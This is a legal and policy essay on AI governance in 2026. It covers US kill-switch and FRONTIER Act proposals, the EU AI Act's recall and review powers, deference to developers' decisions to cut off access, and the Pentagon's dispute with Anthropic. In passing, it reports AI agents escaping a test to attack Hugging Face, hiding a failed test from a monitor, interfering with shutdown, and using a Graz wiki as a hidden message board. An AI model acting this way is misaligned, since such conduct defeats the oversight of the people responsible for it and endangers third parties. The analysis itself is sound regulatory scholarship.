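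Some covered incidents involve no harm, such as a model hiding an action from a monitoring system or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. An agent that concealed one failed software test from its monitor could therefore trigger the power. But the bill requires any order to be "proportionate" to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Shutting down the whole model over the hidden test would be hard to justify, though restricting that agent might not be. The FRONTIER Act has no general proportionality requirement, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed.

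*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred". A frightening test result would not be enough, since the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI might argue that this exclusion covers its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, although the bill's sponsor cited that attack as proof that the law was needed. The government would reply that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left.

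Developers could reach a court sooner under this bill than under the FRONTIER Act. They would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Developers could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days. The bill doesn't specify a standard of review, so the arbitrary-and-capricious test would probably apply by default. Orders under the bill have no expiry date, and disobeying one could cost a developer $20 million a day.

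### What Anthropic and OpenAI told California

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom gave a working group two months to suggest how California could strengthen its AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reply Anthropic sent on 15 October. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

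California's attorney general can already seek injunctions under nuisance and unfair competition law, but would have to persuade a judge that those laws cover an AI model. Anthropic's proposal would remove that doubt and supply evidence from people who had examined the model. The FRONTIER Act could undo part of this by stopping states from imposing new rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Its list of blocked subjects does not clearly include a power to ask a court for a suspension, so California might still be able to seek one but lack the evaluators' reports it needs to support the request.

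OpenAI sent its own advice on 20 October. According to Stanciuc, it supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Under this approach, a developer would have to be able to switch a model off, but no court could order it to do so under the new law. Anthropic also supports being able to shut models down quickly, but warned that a law limited to shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer's access.

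Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. It proposed letting the government block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. An advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody has to prove a particular model dangerous, although someone would have to decide which models count as much stronger.

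### The Senate talks and the new Congress

Senate negotiators considered a proposal closer to a reasonable-care standard. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the Commerce Secretary might get power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send in government auditors. Developers would therefore bear the burden before any emergency. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, but had not settled how much power each side would have. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and the senators had not agreed on a bill.

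The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Its author, Representative Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

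Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic party would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

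## Continuing supervision under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that US lawmakers are still debating. The Commission's AI Office, a permanent supervisor, receives developers' reasons for releasing their most capable models and can keep questioning those reasons while the models are on sale.

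Supporters of this arrangement argue that someone outside the company should examine the substance of its risk decisions, and that only a standing body can learn enough to do it well. Unlike a court, a supervisor also sees the releases that go well, so it can compare a doubtful safety report with better ones. Some supporters want the EU to check more closely. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to verify test results and the amount of computing power used.

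### Duties on providers of the most capable models

The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". As *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A systemic risk is one that comes with such capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Many separate thefts like the one from the clinic could therefore count together, which they could not under the FRONTIER Act, though one theft would not be a systemic risk.

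Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, including by attacking them, to protect them against theft, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. This last duty goes further than California's SB 53 because it concerns the risk itself as well as the company's promises. A provider that fully followed its own framework could arguably still breach Article 55 by failing to mitigate a serious risk.

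The human-oversight and record-keeping rules that Montagnani and Passador apply to boardrooms are in another part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. The EU has postponed that part to 2027 and 2028, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), but the rules on general-purpose models already apply.

### What the Commission can demand

| Power | Condition | Use by early December 2026 |
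|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to assess compliance | Several rounds of requests |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | None known |
| Require mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | None known |
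| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | None known |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None known |

Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but it omits Article 55, which covers systemic risk. If a provider neglects such a risk, the Commission must therefore evaluate the model before it can require mitigation. The clause on recalls mentions no evaluation, so the Act, read literally, makes it easier to recall a model than to require a milder measure such as a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires the Commission to choose the mildest measure that works.

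A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access for an Article 92 evaluation.

Only the fine depends on fault, and it requires at least negligence. Even a careful and honest provider could lose the right to sell its model in Europe, much as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

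The AI Office can also settle a case. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition law, where companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

### From questions to a possible investigation

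The European Commission says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

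The Commission's tone changed as more incidents came to light. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model "in extreme cases", Cornelißen reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Lisbon that her officials had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The officials asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

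Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests.

The companies may reply that the Act does not cover the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

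### The release decision in the Code of Practice

Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code's safety chapter lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

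The choice has limits. For each main risk, the company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards.

Suppose a company decides that an agent is acceptable if it can break into no more than 10% of a set of realistic test networks, and the agent breaks into 8%. The company must then explain why a margin of two percentage points is enough. Its engineers' confidence would be a poor justification if last year's agent turned out to be twice as capable as its tests had suggested.

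The explanation goes into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision in detail, name foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification, and describe who influenced the decision. It must also include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples from each, so that officials can see what the agent did. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months. If it plans a change that would seriously undermine the original justification, such as giving the agent new tools, it must repeat the assessment before releasing the change.

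A company must give the AI Office its report by the day the model goes on the market, but does not need the Office's approval to release it. The Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report with the company's reasons. Under the Code, good faith can therefore extend the reporting deadline, but it does not protect the decision from examination.

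### How far the AI Office can reject a company's judgment

Signing the Code does not settle whether a company has obeyed the Act, and the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the Code as giving a presumption of conformity, but Article 55 of the Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. It lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

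The AI Office's position is strongest when a company has skipped a step, for instance by leaving out the safety margin. It is also strong when evidence contradicts the company's claims. If officials test the agent under Article 92, give it more time on each network, and find that it breaks into 14% of the networks, the company has not met its own criterion.

A pure disagreement about risk is harder. Suppose the AI Office accepts the 8% figure but thinks an agent this capable is too dangerous to sell to the public. The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the Act's criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the concrete assessment to companies. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticizes the Code for giving too little guidance on how to make its required risk tiers and thresholds work. Officials therefore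 have no published number to compare with the company's 10%.

However, the Act does not require the AI Office to defer to a developer's own criteria for acceptable risk. EU judges have long held that public authorities decide how much risk society should accept, and the AI Office could argue that a company's criteria cannot replace that decision. It would still need "serious and substantiated concern" before it could require mitigation. This requirement gives developers some protection against unsupported suspicion, but probably little against a worrying test result that they cannot explain.

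### What an EU court would check

A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Recital 169 of the Act confirms that all Commission decisions under it are open to judicial review. The judges decide for themselves what the Act means and whether the facts are accurate. They also check that the Commission gave adequate reasons and followed the required procedure. They review complex technical assessments less strictly, looking for a "manifest error", meaning a mistake serious enough to make the assessment implausible.

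*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) best shows how demanding this test can be. Tetra Laval, which owned the drinks-carton maker Tetra Pak, bought Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The General Court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its economic assessment with their own.

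The Court of Justice rejected that complaint. It accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion, but held that judges must still check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. Good evidence was especially important because the Commission was predicting behaviour through a long chain of cause and effect. The Commission had also been wrong to disregard Tetra's promises not to exploit its position.

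A decision to withdraw an AI model would usually rest on a prediction too. If the AI Office feared that criminals would use an agent against hospitals, the court would ask whether the Office's tests resembled real attacks and whether it had considered the company's offer to sell only to vetted customers. The court would not rerun the tests or choose between two plausible readings of the results.

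EU courts require less certainty when public health is at stake. In *Alpharma v Council* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, though scientists had not established how much it contributed to drug-resistant infections in people. The court held that authorities may act before a risk is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A model's first alarming test results could fall between *Alpharma*, which the Commission would cite, and *Tetra Laval*, which the developer would cite.

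Under the principle of proportionality, even a well-founded concern does not justify every measure. If switching off an agent's hacking tools would deal with the danger, withdrawing the agent completely is unnecessary. The Commission still has some latitude, because in technical fields EU judges often intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

The court reviews fines most strictly. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission imposed the €600 million fine and the judges thought €200 million fairer, they could lower it to that amount.

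Early cases under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggest how this mix of strictness and restraint works in practice. In September 2025, the General Court annulled Meta's and TikTok's supervision fees because the Commission had set the method for calculating them in the wrong type of legal act. Two months later, the court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform. The judges saw no manifest error in the legislature's view that marketplaces with more than 45 million users can pose systemic risks. Neither ruling concerned the Commission's assessment of one company's safeguards, which a dispute over an AI model would probably involve.

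A favourable judgment in Luxembourg may also come too late. A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision, and the court's president will suspend it only if the developer has an arguable case and faces serious, irreparable harm. EU judges rarely count lost revenue as such harm unless it threatens the company's survival. The first judgment in *Tetra Laval* took almost a year under a fast-track procedure, and a frontier developer may well have replaced its model in that time.

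### Staff, speed and releases withheld from Europe

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Divided among a dozen frontier developers, the safety staff would come to about three per company. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another policy group, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible, but three people would still struggle to repeat the tests run by a company that employs hundreds of researchers.

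The AI Office has not been fast either. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission will open formal proceedings in December at the earliest. The Act does not require this pace, since the Commission can act without first holding a dialogue and Article 93 sets no waiting period for a restriction. But officials who prefer to talk first will usually be slower than the US Commerce Department was in June.

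A supervisor can best answer these objections by pointing to its access to information, but that access has so far been incomplete. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Cornelißen describes a case in which OpenAI's agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, and the Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report.

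A court confined to reviewing for bad faith would have learned even less, so these failures are not an argument for limited review. They do suggest that the right to inspect a model is of little use until someone exercises it. The AI Office would learn more from evaluating one or two leading models under Article 92 than from another round of questions, and it would also see whether the companies' own reports are trustworthy.

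Strict supervision may also lead companies to withhold models from Europe. In 2024 Meta kept a new Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data. When a company withholds a useful model, European clinics lose a tool for finding their own security flaws, while criminals elsewhere can still use it against them. But Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act succeeds if a company keeps a model out of Europe because it is dangerous, but officials will often be unable to tell whether that was the reason or the company wanted to avoid the paperwork.

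The Commission is also a political body with trade interests to protect. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Such a threat could make officials reluctant to restrict an American model even when they have good evidence, and judicial review offers no remedy if the Commission never makes a decision.

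Withdrawal also covers only the European market. A ban on selling OpenAI's models in Europe would not have kept the company's own agents off the wiki in Graz. To prevent such incidents, the EU has to rely on the duty to mitigate risks from development, backed by fines based on worldwide turnover.

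## Whether decisions to restrict access deserve more deference

The AI Office can make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, but the AI Act gives it no power to make one keep serving a customer. The new American safety laws do not create such a power either. A customer who loses access has to rely on older law on contracts, competition and online moderation, which leaves companies a lot of freedom.

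Suppose a software firm has built a triage tool on an AI developer's model, and 40 hospitals use it to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Nurses often ask it about overdoses. The developer's monitoring system wrongly flags these questions as attempts to poison someone and closes the firm's account on a Friday evening. The firm wants its account back and compensation for the weekend the tool was unavailable. A court could ask only whether the developer acted honestly, or it could ask whether a careful company would have phoned the firm first.

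### Why caution might deserve more room

A careless release can injure strangers, but a mistaken restriction mainly hurts the customer, who chose the service and can often switch to a rival. Accident law has long made a similar distinction. In *H.R. Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to maintain pressure at a city's hydrants, and New York's highest court rejected the owner's claim against the company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo distinguished a defendant who has "launched a force or instrument of harm" from one whose inaction is only "a refusal to become an instrument for good".

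Strict review could also discourage caution. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags 100 accounts. Five belong to criminals who would each steal $1 million, and the other 95 belong to honest customers who would each lose $20,000 if the developer blocked them. Blocking all 100 prevents $5 million in thefts and costs the honest customers $1.9 million. But if the honest customers can recover their losses from the developer and the theft victims cannot, the developer saves $1.9 million by leaving every account open.

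The same numbers do not justify complete deference. If an employee could tell honest customers from criminals for $1,000 per account, checking every account would cost $100,000 and spare the honest customers most of their losses. A duty to recheck an account when the customer complains could therefore be worth far more than it costs, and no judge would have to decide who is a criminal.

### Cutting access for other reasons

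Developers can also restrict access for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes coding tools, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. These are ordinary business reasons, but they don't justify extra deference, because the restriction didn't protect third parties from harm.

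A developer could also close the account of a journalist who was using its model to investigate the company, claiming the activity was suspicious. A developer whose model ran inside a government's systems could threaten to withdraw the model to change a policy. A bad-faith test covers these motives in principle, but the customer would have to prove them without the monitoring data, which only the developer has.

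Customers' dependence on a system also weakens Cardozo's distinction. A hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around the triage tool cannot easily go back to paper on a busy night, and the patients who wait longer as a result have no relationship with the developer. Retiring a model that customers rely on can do the same damage.

### Section 230 and blocking in good faith

US internet law has favoured restriction since the 1990s. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that an online service could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards, so a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act. Under section 230(c)(2), a provider of an "interactive computer service" is not liable for action taken in good faith to restrict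 access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

This is close to a pure bad-faith test, because it depends on the provider's own opinion of the material. How far it covers AI models is unclear. A model that runs on the developer's servers probably qualifies as an interactive computer service, since the definition includes systems that let many users reach a server. The "material" that the developer has restricted is harder to identify. The nurses' questions may count as material, but the triage firm has lost a working tool. When a model declines to answer a question, the answer does not yet exist, so the developer has arguably not restricted access to anything.

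The protection has limits when the blocked party is a competitor. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), Malwarebytes' security program had flagged its rival Enigma's products as potentially unwanted and blocked them. A federal appeals court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma had plausibly alleged such a motive, so its suit could continue.

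Social media companies often rely instead on section 230(c)(1), which does not require good faith. That provision prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A developer could invoke it after closing an account over what a user typed. The defense is weaker in a dispute about the model's own answers, because the developer may be partly responsible for creating them.

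### Contractual discretion and Braganza

The triage firm's best claim may be for breach of contract. Limited review, taken literally, would exclude that claim, but few of its defenders would want to let developers break contracts with their customers.

US contracts generally include an implied duty of good faith, which stops a company from using a discretionary power to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. But California's Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992) that this duty cannot forbid what a contract expressly allows. Twitter's terms let it suspend accounts "for any or no reason", and a California appeals court cited those words, as well as section 230, when it rejected a banned journalist's claims in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021). The triage firm would probably lose under such a clause, but it would have a real chance if the contract allowed suspension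 only when the developer "reasonably believes" that a customer has broken its rules. Large customers can negotiate for that wording, unlike most individual subscribers.

English courts look more closely at how a company used its discretion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared from an oil tanker in the Atlantic. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his wilful act had caused his death. BP decided he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three to two, because BP had not considered whether its evidence was strong enough to support such a serious and unlikely conclusion.

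Under *Braganza*, a company must act in good faith, consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, and must not reach a result that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. English judges borrowed this test from the review of public authorities, and it resembles the rationality standard that US courts apply to agencies. The triage firm could win by proving that the developer never considered that the firm's customers were hospitals, but persuading the judge that its nurses were harmless would not be enough. However, courts expect more of employers than of commercial parties. They also generally do not apply the test to an unconditional right to end a contract, so a developer with good lawyers will include such a right in its terms.

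### Free speech and competition

The First Amendment may limit laws that force developers to serve particular users. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social networks remove posts and ban users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. The majority also said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views.

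A developer could argue that its rules on what a model will say are editorial choices of the same kind. The argument is much weaker for the triage account, since nobody would take closing it as a statement of opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide what to remove. The First Amendment binds only the government, so customers cannot use it against a private developer.

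US competition law gives excluded rivals little help either. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies are generally free to choose their customers. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) is a narrow exception. In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift pass with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it tickets even at full price. The Windsurf episode also involved ending an established relationship, but a claim of this type requires monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of getting it, and Windsurf could buy comparable models from other developers.

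A dominant developer in Europe would have less freedom to restrict access. *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025) concerned Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its in-car system, work with an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be an abuse of a dominant position even if the app could survive without access, because Google had built the system for outside apps to use. Google could justify a refusal if access would endanger the system's security. By analogy, a dominant AI developer that cut off a rival for safety reasons would have to prove the danger, and an honest belief in it would not be enough.

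### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act concentrates on procedure. A hosting service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by software alone. The user can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

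These duties would suit the triage firm, but they probably do not cover it fully. A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. Chatbots store conversations but mainly generate answers, so it is unsettled whether they count as hosting services. An online platform also distributes users' information to the public, which a private triage tool does not do. An online store where users publish their own customised chatbots would be easier to classify as a platform. If a regulator treated a chatbot's search function as a search engine, that alone would not make the duties on reasons and complaints apply.

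Similar rules in the United States would be tested against the First Amendment. The Florida and Texas laws also required social networks to explain their removals, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether this unduly burdened the companies' expression. A rule requiring a short explanation to a business customer that has lost a paid service should be easier to defend than one requiring an explanation for each of millions of deleted posts.

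### The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's usage limits

In 2026 a government customer penalised Anthropic for refusing to lift restrictions on its model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two restrictions but gave up most of the others.

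On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes.

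Anthropic had to sue in two courts because one of the statutes requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court decided Anthropic's challenge in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The exclusion from the department's supply chain under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
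| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| The department's reasons | Arbitrary and capricious | "Ample support" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term caused the exclusion |
| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Satisfied by prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
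| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The exclusion stands |

The rulings conflict partly because they rest on different statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because their own statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the word "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic's good faith was therefore no defence.

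The courts also viewed the danger differently. In California, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new model first. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the ruling on the Chinese textile company, focused on what Anthropic could build into a model through training. He noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. One of those refusals looks less serious in Lin's account. A health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

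The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile because the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, and then required the government to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. She held that the government had not proved this, because the usage limits had caused no alarm for two years and Hegseth made his threat only after the dispute reached the press. The majority in Washington instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. According to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas reasoned that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the department acted only when negotiations collapsed.

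Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, but that officials came close to admitting that speech was part of the motive when they attacked a "WOKE COMPANY" and its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

Both courts accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but they disagreed about how much further the government could go. Neither decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise or ordered the company to drop them. In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern is well founded because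 commercial models commonly include trained refusals, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. On the other side, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Although that uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, it is a weak reason for telling contractors to cut ties unrelated to military work.

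Caution can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the penalties imposed on it in February and March would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

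### A court order to keep a user out

Courts can also compel a restriction. In the San Francisco case of the woman who feared her former partner, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing on 6 May, Bloomberg Government reported. Her lawyers had requested a broader order in the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asking the judge to bar him from every OpenAI product and make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts.

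The plaintiff complained mainly that OpenAI had lifted a restriction. She alleged that its safety systems had banned a man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that the company had upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised to him. If that is true, restoring the account was much more like a release than a restriction, because it exposed a third party to danger. Deference to a company's decision to block a user should not extend to its decision to restore his access.

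The order raises a separate problem because the man was not a party and could not argue for his own access. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that OpenAI could choose to exclude the man without raising a First Amendment problem, but that a court order forcing it to do so raised serious concerns. This order is easier to defend because it was short and the plaintiff's evidence included threats. A judge should at least give the user a chance to be heard before issuing a longer one.

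### Matching the standard to the complaint

A decision can both release a model and restrict access to it, as when OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. If the standard of review depended on whether a decision was classified as a release or a restriction, the parties would spend their effort arguing over the classification.

Tying the standard of review to the complaint would be simpler. A third party injured with the model's help could challenge whether the developer took reasonable care. A customer who lost access would have to prove bad faith or a breach of contract or statute, but would also be entitled to reasons and prompt human review. The triage firm could then win if the developer ignored its explanation, but not merely because the monitoring was wrong.

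Deference would be harder to justify when the developer gains from the restriction, for example by excluding a competitor or a critic. A court could then require the developer to produce its monitoring records and prove that safety was the real reason. Delaware law similarly requires directors with a conflict of interest to justify a deal.

Patients harmed by a sudden shutdown are the hardest case for this approach, because they are strangers injured by a restriction. If the developer owed them a full duty of reasonable care, it would again have a reason to leave suspicious accounts open. A narrower duty might avoid this by requiring the developer to give notice before cutting off a customer it knows provides emergency care, unless the danger is immediate. Meanwhile, the developer could block the suspicious questions about poisons and leave the rest of the triage tool running over the weekend.

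## Internal use and reassignment of AI agents

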